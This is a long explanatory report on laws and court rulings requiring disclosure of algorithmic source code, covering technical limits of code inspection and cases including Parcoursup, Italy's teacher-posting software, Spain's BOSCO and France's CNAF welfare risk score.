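# The track record of mandates to disclose algorithms' source code to the public or to regulators

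## What disclosure mandates require and what reading code can show

A disclosure mandate is a law, licence condition or court order that requires a software owner to show its code, data, documents or test results to outsiders. Governments and courts have imposed such mandates on owners of software that counts votes, scores welfare claimants, runs slot machines and ranks online posts. They do so because programs now make or steer decisions that people used to make, and the people affected cannot see how those decisions were reached.

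By 2017, legal scholars had been asking for more openness of this kind for twenty years, but *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) said it was far from obvious what form the openness should take. A later research review, *State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), still found no uniform vocabulary. People who demand "the algorithm" may want any of several different things.

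### What an owner can hand over, and to whom

Programmers write source code, which is more or less readable text, and a program called a compiler translates it into the zeros and ones that a chip executes. Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues write in *Seeking the Source* (2021) that specialists can work backwards from the compiled program, as analysts of computer viruses routinely do, but that the analysis is far easier and more complete with the source code. Mandates can also cover material other than source code.

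| Material | What it is | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The human-readable instructions from which a running program is built | Whether the running program came from it, and whatever the program loads from elsewhere |
| Compiled program | The machine instructions themselves | The names and comments that would explain them |
| Parameters (weights) | The numbers a model learned from data, which determine its output; usually stored apart from the code | In a large model, why those numbers give a particular answer |
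| Training data | The examples from which the model learned | What the model took from them |
| Configuration | Settings that fix thresholds and switch functions on or off | The logic that the settings steer |
| Logs | The program's own record of what it did | Events nobody told it to record, and later tampering |
| Test results | Outputs for a chosen set of inputs | Every input nobody tried |

Who receives the material matters as much as what is disclosed. Anyone can read published code, but no one is required to. A regulator can demand answers but may have few staff who can read code. An accredited laboratory, a private testing firm approved by a regulator, has the skill, but the manufacturer usually pays it, so it has an incentive to keep the manufacturer's business. Under EU law, authorities can vet and approve researchers to receive non-public data from large platforms. A court expert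 sees code because a judge orders it, typically under a protective order that forbids copying and confines the work to a computer without an internet connection.

Valderrama and colleagues discuss a definition that prioritizes access by independent experts, because even experts may learn little about a system's effects from a file on a public website. Experts can learn more from ordinary paperwork. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Transparency mechanisms for UK public-sector algorithmic decision-making systems* (2020) rated data protection impact assessments, which describe a system's data sources, purpose and responsible officials, as arguably the most productive tool available in Britain. The public typically cannot obtain these assessments.

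### Reading and running

A competent reader can use static analysis, which means reading code without running it, to learn what data a program takes in, what kind of output it produces and where its behaviour branches. A reader who reaches the relevant line can find a special rule for one postcode, or a field that is missing from the manual.

Some faults can be found only by reading the code. An encrypted version of Telnet, an old protocol for controlling a distant computer, had a bug in the routine that chose its encryption keys, so it used the same key most of the time. Anybody who knew that key could read the traffic. Bellovin and colleagues point out that simple testing would have missed the bug because the encrypted output still looked random.

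People who read code can still miss its flaws. The same article prints a four-line program that should add two numbers, k and l, but instead adds k and 1. The letter and the digit look almost identical in some typefaces, and the comment beside the line describes what the programmer meant to write. Heartbleed is the famous large-scale example. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, an encryption library on which hundreds of thousands of web servers relied, and it sat in public code for more than two years until 2014. Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability* stresses that thousands of first-rate computer scientists worked with that code regularly. Kroll and colleagues add that the best commercial bug-finding tools of the day also missed the flaw, because its structure differed subtly from the patterns they searched for. Heartbleed is good evidence that publishing code does not guarantee attentive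 readers, but it does not show how long the same flaw would have lasted in code that nobody outside could read.

Running the program avoids some of these problems, because the tester sees what it does instead of predicting it from the code. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs, while white-box access to internals such as code, parameters or logs helps the tester choose more informative inputs. But there can be too many possible inputs to test them all. A form with twenty yes-or-no questions has 1,048,576 possible sets of answers, and one with forty has more than a trillion. Reading the code can reduce the number of tests needed. If it shows that a program treats every age from 25 to 60 alike, one test can stand in for thirty-six.

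Testing can also miss bugs that appear only under rare conditions. The bug that stopped the first launch of the Space Shuttle *Columbia* on the pad could arise in only one of every sixty-seven start-ups of its computers. A black-box tester who sees a program accept one applicant and reject a nearly identical one learns little about the reason, because a deliberate exception and an over-sensitive formula can produce the same results.

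There is also a mathematical limit to what analysing code can show. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, applies to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as whether it ever prints the word "reject". No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. The proof relies on Alan Turing's earlier result that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will eventually finish or run for ever. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program prints "reject". One could then take any program, suppress its output, and add a last line that prints "reject". The new program would print the word exactly when the original finishes, so the checker would answer Turing's question for every program, which he proved impossible.

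The theorem rules out a universal checker, but it is still possible to prove a fact about one particular program, and engineers who write code with proof in mind do so. The aviation industry uses such methods to ensure that guidance software does not crash. But an inspector cannot count on a tool that will give an answer for whatever code an owner hands over.

### When the rule is not in the code

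Suppose a lender publishes the whole of the following (invented) program.

```
weights, cutoff = load("model.dat")
form = read_application()
score = weights[0] * form.missed_payments
      + weights[1] * form.years_at_address
if score > cutoff: print("reject")
else:              print("approve")
```

A reader of the code learns that the program weights two facts about each applicant and rejects anyone who scores above a cutoff. The weights, which determine how much each fact matters, are in the file model.dat, along with the cutoff. If the file holds a weight of 1 for missed payments, a weight of 0 for years at the current address, and a cutoff of 2, the program rejects an applicant with three missed payments and one year at the address, and approves one with no missed payments and ten years. If the two weights are swapped, the same code approves the first applicant and rejects the second.

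In this case, disclosing three numbers would make the rule clear. A model with billions of parameters has the same basic arrangement, but even its parameter file doesn't state a rule plainly, though it does let outsiders run the model on cases they choose. Kroll and colleagues write that machine-learning code reveals the method of learning but not the rule learned from the data. An owner can therefore comply fully with a mandate that covers only "source code" while disclosing almost nothing about how the system decides.

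### The build match

Complete and readable code proves nothing about a decision unless that code made the decision. Inspectors therefore need a build match, which is proof that the running program came from the source code they read. The usual method is to compile the source independently, with the same compiler and settings, and compare the result with the copy on the machine. In practice, inspectors compare hashes, short digital fingerprints that change if any part of a file changes. Compilers often write the time or a folder name into their output, so two builds of the same source can differ, and an owner may have to rework the build process before the comparison is useful.

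The match also has to cover more than the main program. Most software uses libraries written by others, and the same line of code can do very different things depending on the version of a single library. A system that keeps learning after each decision will have changed before anyone finishes reading its code. Randomness adds another problem, because the operator of a computerised lottery could run fair code a thousand times and announce only the draw they preferred. Kroll and colleagues therefore hold that reviewing a lottery's code, even with its data and operating environment, cannot show that the code produced a given result.

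### Neither necessary nor sufficient?

Kroll and colleagues conclude that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. The limits described above explain why it can be insufficient. The argument that it is often unnecessary rests largely on cryptography. Before an agency knows who will apply, it can publish a commitment, a string of digits that fixes its decision rule without revealing it. After each decision, it publishes a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed rule and this person's data give this result, without disclosing either. Outsiders can then check that the agency applied the same rule to everyone. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, and concede that a regular procedure may still be a bad policy.

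But designers have to build such proofs into the system. *Accountable Algorithms* says that the tools available during design are far more powerful than any that can be added later. If a system is already in use and its owner never planned for such proofs, either an outsider examines it or everyone else has to take the owner's word.

Bellovin and colleagues, who write about software that produces evidence in criminal trials, argue that secrecy leaves owners to check their own software, and that even honest owners do this poorly. Programmers overlook their own errors, as writers overlook their own typos. Colleagues who review the code tend to share the author's training and so make the same mistakes. Testers check a program against its specification, so they miss errors in the specification itself. Of fifty security flaws that Carl Landwehr and colleagues examined in 1994, twenty-two began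 in the requirements or the specification. The best-documented support for outside review comes from voting machines, where independent auditors repeatedly found flaws in products that had already passed certification.

Bellovin and colleagues accept that there is probably no compelling need for the code when the inputs survive and the other side has everything needed to recalculate the result. Both articles therefore favor evidence that does not depend on trusting the program. When such evidence is missing, one recommends opening the code, and the other recommends redesigning the system. Redesign is the better answer for software that has yet to be written, but it does little for someone whom an existing program has already been used to judge.

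### The standard objections

Owners who resist disclosure mostly cite trade secrets, security or the risk that people will game the rules. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* observes that vendors do much to shape these arguments. Their influence is a reason to ask for specifics each time an owner makes one.

The trade-secret objection is that code embodies expensive research, that rivals would steal it, and that firms would then invest less; the Niskanen Center's *Whither Algorithmic Accountability* makes a similar argument. The objection has led to refused records requests, confidentiality agreements and, increasingly, treaty clauses. The standard clause, quoted in the Blavatnik School of Government's *AI governance and the future of digital trade policy* (2024), commits governments not to require the transfer of source code or access to it. Irion (2022) reported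 that 86 members of the World Trade Organization were negotiating rules that included such a clause. The technology lobby group CCIA treats source code disclosure as a trade barrier in *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions in Recent Agreements* (2026), its guide to recent American deals.

These clauses have exceptions. The trade agreement whose text India and the EU released in February 2026 forbids India from demanding source code as a condition of sale or use, but allows access for investigations, inspections and court proceedings. Kushe (2026), in *How India's New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, objects that such access seems to arise only once a case is under way, which leaves regulators without clear authority to examine a high-risk system before it spreads. The trade-secret objection is a reasonable argument for limiting who sees the code, which protective orders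 exist to do, but a much weaker argument for letting nobody see it.

Owners and agencies worry that attackers will read the code too, so they ask for redactions, review in a closed room or an outright exemption. The classic answer comes from the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a cipher system must stay safe even if the enemy captures it, so that only the key needs to be secret. But this is a rule for designing systems, and it does little to protect the users of a badly built one whose faults are still there when the code is published. The security objection has real force until those faults are repaired.

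The usual example of the gaming objection is tax. If filers know which entries trigger an audit, cheats will change those entries, which will then no longer help identify cheating. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that such gaming works only in a narrow range of situations. They ask how closely the measured sign is tied to what matters, how easily people can alter it, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision. A borrower who starts paying on time after learning that late payments count has not deceived the lender. Secrecy may not even benefit the firm. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2020), a theoretical model, identifies a broad set of conditions under which a company gains by showing its algorithm to the users it affects. Where gaming is a danger, an agency can publish its rule and still pick some audits at random.

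Disclosing training data or logs also raises privacy problems, because they may contain the financial or medical details of people who never agreed to the inspection. Statutes sometimes prohibit disclosing such details altogether.

### Five questions for each case

How often the benefits and the harms come about is a matter of record, and five questions make very different regimes comparable.

1. Did outsiders really get access? A statute can promise code that never arrives, and an owner can deliver an old version or leave out the parameters.
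2. Did they find a problem? Disclosure surfaced a problem if it led an outsider to a fault that the owner had not made public and that the access helped to find.
3. Could they have found it without access? The Telnet bug needed the code. A program that turns down one group far more often than another may give itself away in its results.
4. Did anything change? The owner might repair or withdraw the system, a court might throw out a decision, or everyone might carry on as before.
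5. What did disclosure cost? The bill includes fees, staff time and delay, along with any theft, attack or gaming that actually followed, which may be more or less than the owner predicted.

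## Government code as a public record in France, Italy and Spain

A government that writes its own software holds the source code much as it holds memos and contracts. A citizen can therefore try to get it through a freedom-of-information request, which is a legal demand for a document that the state holds. This route needs no special law on algorithms, but someone has to establish that code counts as a document. France did so by statute, while in Italy and Spain people had to sue for the code.

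### France: a right to code, with exceptions

The Digital Republic Act of October 2016 added source code to France's statutory list of administrative documents. CADA, the independent commission that handles disputes over such documents, had already treated source code as one in January 2015, when it advised the tax authority to give a researcher the code that calculates income tax. A Paris court ordered the code's release in March 2016.

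Anyone can ask for a document without giving a reason. If the agency refuses, or doesn't reply within a month, the requester must go to CADA before going to court. CADA's opinion is not binding, so an agency can ignore it and wait for a court to rule. An agency may withhold code whose release would harm national defence, public security, the detection of offences or the security of government information systems. The exemption for detecting offences came up again over France's welfare risk score. Privacy, business secrets and other people's copyright also limit access. If only part of a document is sensitive, the agency is supposed to release the rest.

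An early test involved APB, the national system that matched school-leavers to degree courses in France until 2017. A pupils' association, Droits des lycéens, asked for the system's source code, and CADA advised in the association's favour. The education ministry sent the code in October 2016 as scanned pages, so anyone who wanted to test the program had to retype it first.

The pages covered how APB sorted applicants to oversubscribed courses that could not select on merit. It gave priority by home district and by how high an applicant had placed the course on their list, then drew lots among those still tied. The draw was already public knowledge, because a court in Bordeaux had ruled against it in June 2016, months before the code arrived. The code confirmed the draw and showed where it came in the sequence. APB ended because of public anger in summer 2017, when many applicants lost out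 in the draw, and a formal notice from the data protection authority. The authority objected that software was making the decisions with no human involvement.

Its successor, Parcoursup, opened in 2018, and the ministry published the code of the national matching stage that May. A committee for each course first ranks its applicants. The national program then adjusts the ranking to respect quotas, such as a minimum share of scholarship holders, and sends out as many offers as there are places. Whenever somebody declines, the offer passes to the next person on the list. The published code shows that an applicant who is 300th on the adjusted list for a course with 100 places will get an offer once 200 of the people ahead of her have declined. It does not show why the committee ranked her where it did.

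Committees with thousands of applications to read often used a spreadsheet to calculate a weighted average of marks, and the ranking depended largely on the weights. Under the law that created Parcoursup, applicants can ask for the criteria and the academic reasons in their own case, but third parties cannot, because Parliament wanted to keep the committees' deliberations secret. The student union UNEF asked the University of the Antilles for its local procedure. A court in Guadeloupe ordered the university to hand it over, but the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, overturned the order in June 2019.

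UNEF then challenged the law itself before the Constitutional Council, which decided the case on 3 April 2020. The Council recognised a constitutional right of access to administrative documents, but accepted that secrecy protects the committees' independence. It upheld the law on the condition that, once admissions are over, each institution publishes the criteria it used and says how far it relied on an algorithm. A written report is enough, so outsiders learn which factors counted but not necessarily how much each one counted. This gap is serious because the weights can decide the outcome, as they did in the invented lender's program.

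The matching code was also a very small part of Parcoursup. The Cour des comptes, the national audit office, reported in 2020 that 99 percent of the system's code remained closed. The Paris administrative court refused to order the release of the full code, ruling that this would expose vulnerabilities. The campaign group FSFE (Free Software Foundation Europe), in *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), cites Parcoursup as a case where French courts blocked access even after the Act came into force. France did publish the code for the mechanical stage of admissions, but the local judgments that applicants most wanted explained remained largely undisclosed.

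### Italy: the program that posted teachers

Italian courts went further. After a 2015 school reform, the education ministry used software written by contractors to assign teachers to posts across the country. Many were sent to provinces far from home, and some found that colleagues with lower scores had obtained posts they wanted. When a teachers' union asked for the code, the ministry offered a description of how the program worked. In March 2017 the regional administrative court for Lazio held that this was not enough. It ruled that the union was entitled to read the code because the software had in effect made the administrative decision, and that copyright did not prevent disclosure.

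Experts from two universities in Rome then examined the code and harshly criticised it as bloated and needlessly complicated. They needed the code to find this, but the finding does not explain why the program sent a particular teacher to a particular town. To explain that, the experts would have needed that year's applications and vacancies, and a version of the program that they could run on them.

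The teachers won their larger victory in April 2019, when the Consiglio di Stato, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for a group of them because nobody could explain how the ministry's program had allocated the posts. Reading the code helped to show how bad the program was, but the teachers did not have to prove a bug to win. The judges held that an authority that automates a decision must be able to state the rule in terms that the people affected and a court can understand. In December 2019 the same court added that companies that supply such software to the state accept that it must be transparent, and cannot plead confidentiality.

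### Spain: BOSCO and the electricity discount

Spain's case has produced the most detailed judgment of the three. Since 2009 the government has subsidised poorer households' electricity bills through a discount called the *bono social*. After a court ruling in 2016, it tightened the rules and made everyone register again by the end of 2018. It launched a program called BOSCO in November 2017 to check applications.

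An electricity company enters the applicant's and household's details. BOSCO checks them against official records and returns a green flag, a red flag, or a notice that it could not complete the check. The company must follow the result. A refused applicant can complain to the consumer authorities, but BOSCO gives no reasons for a red flag, as the Supreme Court's *Sentencia 1119/2025* (2025) notes.

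Far fewer people got the discount than the government had expected. *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), by the Madrid non-profit Civio, put the number at 1.1 million out of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries, against an official forecast of 2.5 million. FSFE's later count was higher, at almost 1.5 million, but still well below the 2.4 million under the old scheme. The research group AlgorithmWatch wrote in *Spain* that half a million people had been refused although they might be eligible. None of these figures measures software errors. Civio blamed a mixture of a complicated application process, faulty software and the lack of information about refusals.

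Refused applicants began contacting Civio, and their cases gave it firmer evidence. According to FSFE, one was a retired widow who was entitled to the discount whatever her income, but BOSCO automatically rejected her. Civio reported that the program was wrongly refusing widows and demanding a form of consent from large families that the law did not require. Civio had established both faults by 2019 without seeing the code, because anyone who knows the rule, the applicant's circumstances and the result can spot the contradiction.

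In September 2018 Civio asked the ministry responsible for energy for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that explained how it worked. The ministry did not reply. It later told Spain's transparency council, which hears complaints about such requests, that source code was not public information because it was neither "content" nor a "document". The council thought copyright protected the code, and in February 2019 it ordered the ministry to release everything else. Civio received a functional analysis, which sets out what the program does and how, and a set of test cases, which lists the situations an applicant might be in and BOSCO's response to each.

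The judge who heard Civio's case in 2021 reasoned that these two documents showed how the system worked and that it worked correctly, so Civio's allegation of errors had no basis. But the judge was relying on the ministry's own description of the program to conclude that the program matched that description. Civio lost again on appeal in April 2024.

The Supreme Court reversed both decisions on 11 September 2025. The government's lawyers had argued that BOSCO was just a tool, and that anyone who disagreed with a refusal could challenge the refusal itself. The judges answered that the program effectively decides who gets the discount, that it does so without giving reasons, and that automation multiplies any mistake. They also noted that Spain had no independent authority to check such programs. A functional explanation from the program's owner could not replace the code, because nobody could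 use it to verify that BOSCO's instructions followed the law.

On copyright, the Tribunal Supremo accepted that the state owned the program and that the code was protected, a point Civio conceded at the hearing. The judges reasoned that copyright lets authors recover their investment and rewards them for creating more, and that these aims carry little weight when a public body writes a program to perform a legal duty and has no competitors. Conditions such as a ban on passing the code on, or a signed promise to use it only for the stated purpose, could reduce the remaining risk of misuse. By then the transparency council had changed its mind about access to algorithms and withdrawn from the case.

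The court ordered the state to give Civio access to the code. At the end of 2025, Civio was still waiting for it and listed enforcement of the ruling among its aims for 2026. In August 2026, the timeline in Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* still ended with the judgment, and neither that page nor Civio's English-language news list mentioned that the code had been delivered or that anything had been found in it. Spanish authorities have often failed to obey transparency rulings. Civio counted 324 such cases in central government between 2015 and March 2025, and 942 more at regional and local level.

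The Spanish litigation has established an important right, but complaints and ordinary documents revealed the known faults in BOSCO. Civio wanted the code so it could check whether the program contains others.

### Does releasing the code endanger the system?

The lower Spanish courts relied heavily on a report by the official whose unit runs BOSCO. He argued that an attacker who studied the code might find a flaw nobody else knew about (a zero-day vulnerability), and that the ministry's staff would not notice the attack or have a patch ready. The attacker could read or alter records showing who was disabled or had suffered gender violence, and might reach other government databases. The attacker could also use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency, a possibility that Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) put near the top of its account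 of the appeal ruling.

Some of this is plausible, and a ministry cannot take the code back once it is public. A leak would harm the applicants, who had no say in the matter. The lower courts found as a fact that disclosure would increase the risk, and the Supreme Court could not revisit that finding.

The report is much weaker on how large the increase would be. Part of it concerned undiscovered flaws in the operating system and other bought-in products, whose code Civio had not requested. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre, which supported the ministry, wrote that disclosure makes the vulnerabilities of any application more severe. The Tribunal Supremo held that this generality weakened the government's case. If a risk common to all software were enough to refuse access, no citizen could ever obtain any code, and parliament had not written such an exception into the law. The state had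 to show a specific danger and weigh it against the value of access, and the judges found that it had not described the danger well enough.

They added that openness can improve security, because officials take more care over code that others will read, and outside readers may find flaws early. They cited Radar COVID, the Spanish contact-tracing app, whose code the government had published. But a team that expects to publish can keep passwords and other secrets out of its code from the start, whereas BOSCO's programmers had no reason to expect readers. The same difference separates BOSCO from Switzerland's internet voting system, whose code was also published. These cases show that sensitive systems can be built for inspection, but not that an old system is safe to publish immediately.

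For an old system, the security risk of disclosure depends heavily on which part of the code the requester needs. The rules that decide whether a widow qualifies are already in the law, so an attacker gains little from seeing them in a programming language. An attacker could gain more from the code that handles logins and connects to the tax records. Civio offered to accept just the part that makes the decision, but the first judge rejected the offer as a new claim made too late, and the ministry maintained that it could not separate the parts. France's tax authority faced a similar difficulty. It published most of its income tax program in 2016 but held back a section on security grounds, so outsiders could not reproduce the full calculation. Computer scientists working with the authority later showed that separation was possible, with some work, by rewriting the missing logic in a form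 that it could publish.

The weakness of partial release is that the owner chooses which part to publish. With Parcoursup, the ministry chose the matching stage, and outsiders cannot tell from 1 percent of the code whether the other 99 percent affects the result. An independent reviewer with access to all the code could check this. The conditions that the Spanish judges proposed to protect copyright would also suit such a review, since a reviewer bound by confidentiality can look for errors without exposing the code to attackers. The public would, however, have to rely on the reviewer.

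The security argument also weakens with time. Seven years passed between Civio's request and the Supreme Court's ruling, which gave the ministry ample time to look for and fix any dangerous flaws BOSCO had in 2018. Applicants would have needed those fixes to protect their data whether or not Civio ever saw the code.

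## France's welfare risk score

France's family benefits agency, the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), oversees 101 local offices that pay benefits to 13.8 million households. Since the early 2010s, its program has given each household a monthly score for the risk that it is being overpaid. No law lists the factors, so a household with a high score has no official rule to check the score against. BOSCO, by contrast, applies rules that anyone can look up in the law, so Civio could spot wrong refusals without seeing the code.

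Local offices use the scores to choose whom to investigate. An inspector may then visit the recipient's home unannounced, question the neighbours, go through bank records, and count toothbrushes to estimate how many people live there.

The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net had worked out part of the formula from a data protection opinion, a sociologist's book and articles by officials before it saw any code. Its *Family Branch of the French Welfare System* (2022) listed low income, unstable work, single parenthood, high rent relative to income and frequent contact with the agency as factors that raised the score. The group did not know how much each factor counted. It knew that CNAF also used people's place of residence, but not how this affected the score.

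### Which versions came out

CNAF refused La Quadrature's request for the code. In December 2022 the access commission, CADA, advised that the agency should release earlier versions but could keep the current one secret. CNAF sent La Quadrature old code in March 2023.

*Le Monde*, working with the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, made its own request in June 2023 and received more. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine*, CNAF sent two older models in full and the code of the model then in use, with most of that model's variable names replaced by labels such as "variable_1". Ten names were legible, and the journalists could not tell whether CNAF had meant to leave them in.

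La Quadrature du Net says on its campaign page, *CAF*, that the second model was in use from 2014 to 2018, while Lighthouse Reports says it ran until 2020. CNAF's later technical note, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), explains the difference, as the agency built the next model in 2018 but deployed it only from late 2019. It is simplest to name the last two models by the year CNAF built them.

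| Model | In use | What outsiders received |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2010 to 2014 | Complete code |
| 2014 | 2014 to about the end of 2019 | Complete code |
| 2018 | Late 2019 to January 2026 | La Quadrature: a refusal. *Le Monde*: code with most variable names hidden |
| 2025 | Since January 2026 | Code and weights, which CNAF put online |

CADA accepted the refusal because publishing the current code could hamper the detection of offences. Yet CNAF has mostly described the program as a search for mistakes. In a 2022 press release, the agency said it was looking for signs of error and for inconsistent situations that might lead to overpayment (quoted in the English text of the later court application, Amnesty International 2024). CADA thought it enough that the checks sometimes uncover fraud.

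The worry that claimants would use the code to game the score was reasonable for a few variables but weak for most of the others. By the tests for gaming that Cofone and Strandburg propose, a child's age and a divorce leave little room for it, because a claimant can't easily change a child's age and hiding a divorce would already be fraud. But the 2014 model also counted emails, and anyone can change when they send an email.

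### From household to score

All three models that CNAF disclosed in 2023 use logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. CNAF starts with households it picked at random for an annual survey, so the data is not limited to people it already suspected. Inspectors record how much, if anything, the agency overpaid each household. The regression finds the weights, called coefficients, that best predict which households received a large overpayment.

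For the 2018 model, "large" meant at least €600 in total over six months or more. Lighthouse Reports understood the training manual to mean €600 a month, but CNAF's 2026 note gives the minimum as an average of about €100 a month. The manual's justification for this target was that it was "neither too rare nor too frequent".

The 2014 model uses 33 variables, such as the ages of the children, the benefits received and the number of past addresses. Between them they can take more than 100 values, and each value has a coefficient between -0.81 and +0.89. The program looks up the household's coefficients and adds them, which gives a sum between -12.89 and 9.83. It then turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1:

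```
score = 1 / (1 + e^(-sum))
```

Here e is a constant, about 2.718. A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and higher sums give scores closer to 1.

A household with a score of 0.52 has a sum of 0.08, the natural logarithm of 0.52/0.48. There is no national threshold for a check, because each local office has its own list of high scores. The journalists used 0.6 as an approximate threshold because 89 percent of the people the program flagged had scores at least that high. (CNAF's statistics appear to describe the 2018 model, so this threshold is even rougher for the 2014 one.) A score of 0.6 corresponds to a sum of 0.405, which is 0.325 more than the household has. A single variable that adds 0.33 would therefore raise its score to 0.601, just over the threshold.

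The score depends partly on when a claimant last emailed CNAF. It goes down if the last email was less than two months ago, goes up if it was three or four months ago, and falls again after five months. Lighthouse Reports found that the increase at three or four months could alone push a household from 0.52 past the threshold. The code contains these cutoffs but not the reason for them. The journalists would have needed the training data to find out whether people in that window really made more mistakes or whether the model had picked up a chance pattern.

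Family changes can have a larger effect. *Mémoire en réplique*, a December 2025 court brief by the lawyer Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, gives an odds ratio of 1.85 for widowed, divorced or separated people whose family situation had changed once in the past 18 months. An odds ratio is e raised to the power of the coefficient, so this one adds about 0.62 to the sum and would raise the example household's score from 0.52 to 0.67. A given coefficient has less effect near the ends of the scale, where an extra 0.33 raises a score of 0.953 only to 0.965.

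CNAF wrote its coefficients into the program itself, whereas the invented lender kept its weights in a separate file. Anyone with CNAF's complete code could therefore calculate scores. With only the censored 2018 version, a reader can at best follow the arithmetic and cannot tell whether a given number applies to divorce or to email.

### Testing the model on invented households

Lighthouse Reports and *Le Monde* concentrated on the 2014 model, the latest one with readable variable names. They first compared the effect of each variable by itself. Having a high income cut the score sharply, while having a low disposable income, being young, receiving disability benefit and having children over 18 raised it. Divorce and a declared change in the family had some of the largest effects.

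They then built profiles. For a struggling parent, they set the variable for having children to "true", limited income per household member to between €577 and €942, and varied everything else. This gave the lowest and highest sums such a parent could have. They averaged the curve between those two sums to get the profile's average score.

A family with a stable income had an average score of 0.33, and reached the approximate threshold of 0.6 only if nearly all its other variables took unfavourable values. A person who worked and received disability benefit had an average score of 0.66, which was above the threshold.

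These averages are useful for comparing profiles, but they are not the scores of typical families, because the method treats every sum between the two extremes as equally likely. It gives an average of 0.43 for the model's whole range, regardless of what real households score. Some traits also tend to occur together. For example, having a child between 12 and 18 raises the score, but parents of teenagers are usually over 34, which lowers it. The journalists could not correct for this because they had no data on real combinations of traits. They did find some support in CNAF's figures for 2015, when single-parent families faced more than twice as many investigations as their share of claimants would predict.

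CNAF also released figures for the more than 700,000 investigations that its program had prompted since 2019. In 35 percent of cases, the household had to repay money. Repayments averaged €821 across all investigations and totaled about €604 million. In 17 percent of cases, the agency owed the household money. Random checks in 2016 and 2017 had found such underpayments in about 15 percent of cases, so the program, which CNAF had trained to find overpayments, was hardly better than chance at finding people who were getting too little.

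The most serious gap was that Lighthouse Reports could not get the results for each household. Without them, it could not compare error rates between groups or check whether the program flagged women or ethnic minorities disproportionately. Suppose inspectors visit 100 single mothers and 100 couples because of their scores. If they find overpayments in 60 homes in each group, the score is equally reliable for both. If they find overpayments in 60 of the couples' homes but only 30 of the single mothers', the program is sending inspectors to too many single mothers who have done nothing wrong. Reading the code would not distinguish these cases, because it could be identical in both.

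The code revealed things that La Quadrature had not known in 2022. The group's list of factors that year did not include disability, and nobody outside the agency could have guessed that the score jumped three months after an email. But public documents had already suggested much of what the code showed about poverty and single parents, which the code confirmed with exact weights.

### CNAF's defence

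CNAF did not answer the journalists' detailed questions, but gave them a general statement and an interview. It said the program's purpose was to sort files by complexity rather than to establish a risk score. It said the variables were statistically sound, but offered no evidence for this, and said it used them "without discriminatory intent". It also pointed out that some investigations end with the claimant receiving money. The agency's director, Nicolas Grivel, confirmed that it had never audited any of its models for bias.

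CNAF has since defended the score more fully in court and in its 2026 note. It argues that benefits depend largely on what people declare, that the rules are complicated, and that claimants make mistakes. It has about 700 sworn inspectors for on-site checks, so it has to choose where to send them. The agency says it looks for overpayments because they last longer. It estimates that 60 percent of them are still uncorrected after two years, compared with 10 percent of underpayments. It also says the program can't reinforce its own past selections, because it is trained on random checks and the model is then frozen for several years.

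CNAF accepts that the score targets poorer households more than richer ones, but considers this unavoidable because the benefits most prone to error depend on income. French law allows an agency to take account of economic vulnerability or family situation if it has a legitimate aim and uses necessary and appropriate means. CNAF adds that its score is less likely to flag people with no income at all, because they have less to get wrong in their declarations. Inspectors would visit more of them if households were chosen at random or by how much money they receive.

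Some figures that CNAF published in January 2026 support this defence. In its random samples for 2022 and 2023, 42 percent of households that received more than €250 a month in in-work benefit had a large, long-running overpayment, compared with 11 percent of households that received none of the benefit. Mistakes are therefore more common in some of the groups that the program targets. The published figures do not show whether the score is equally accurate for men and women, or for French and foreign claimants.

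In its press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), CNAF also argues that the score plays a small part, accounting for less than 1 percent of all checks. That is correct, as the score led to 166,000 of 31.5 million checks in 2024. But 92 percent of all checks that year were automatic corrections based on data from other agencies, which few claimants would call inspections. Claimants have most reason to fear on-site checks, and the score prompted 46 percent of the 91,000 carried out that year.

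### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024 La Quadrature, Amnesty International France and thirteen other organisations asked the Conseil d'État to overturn CNAF's refusal to abandon the score (case no. 498440), and ten more joined later. The organisations argue that the score discriminates and uses far more personal data than the search for overpayments justifies. They also invoke the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts significant decisions made by computer alone.

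On the last point, CNAF replies that an inspector decides whether to open a check after considering other information and practical matters such as travel. It also told the court that a check only requires the claimant to answer the inspector's questions. The organisations rely on a 2023 judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself count as a decision.

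Both sides use the same CNAF table, in which 37 percent of households with scores above 0.9 had no check in the following 12 months. A high score therefore does not lead automatically to a visit. But the chance of a check rises steadily with the score, from 28 percent for scores between 0.6 and 0.7 to 63 percent for those above 0.9. Local offices check almost every household in the top 1 percent, according to minutes of a November 2025 CNAF ethics meeting quoted in *Mémoire en observations*, a January 2026 brief by Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh. Inspectors seem to have real discretion over households in the middle of the list but very little over those at the top.

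The variables in the 2018 model were secret, so the organisations challenging it had to base their discrimination claim on the 2014 code. France's ombudsperson for rights, the Défenseure des droits, sided with them in an opinion of 3 October 2025. She wrote that the court could not expect them to produce details they had no means of getting. In French discrimination law, once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to justify its conduct. She thought that the organisations had raised a presumption of indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, and that CNAF had not rebutted the presumption.

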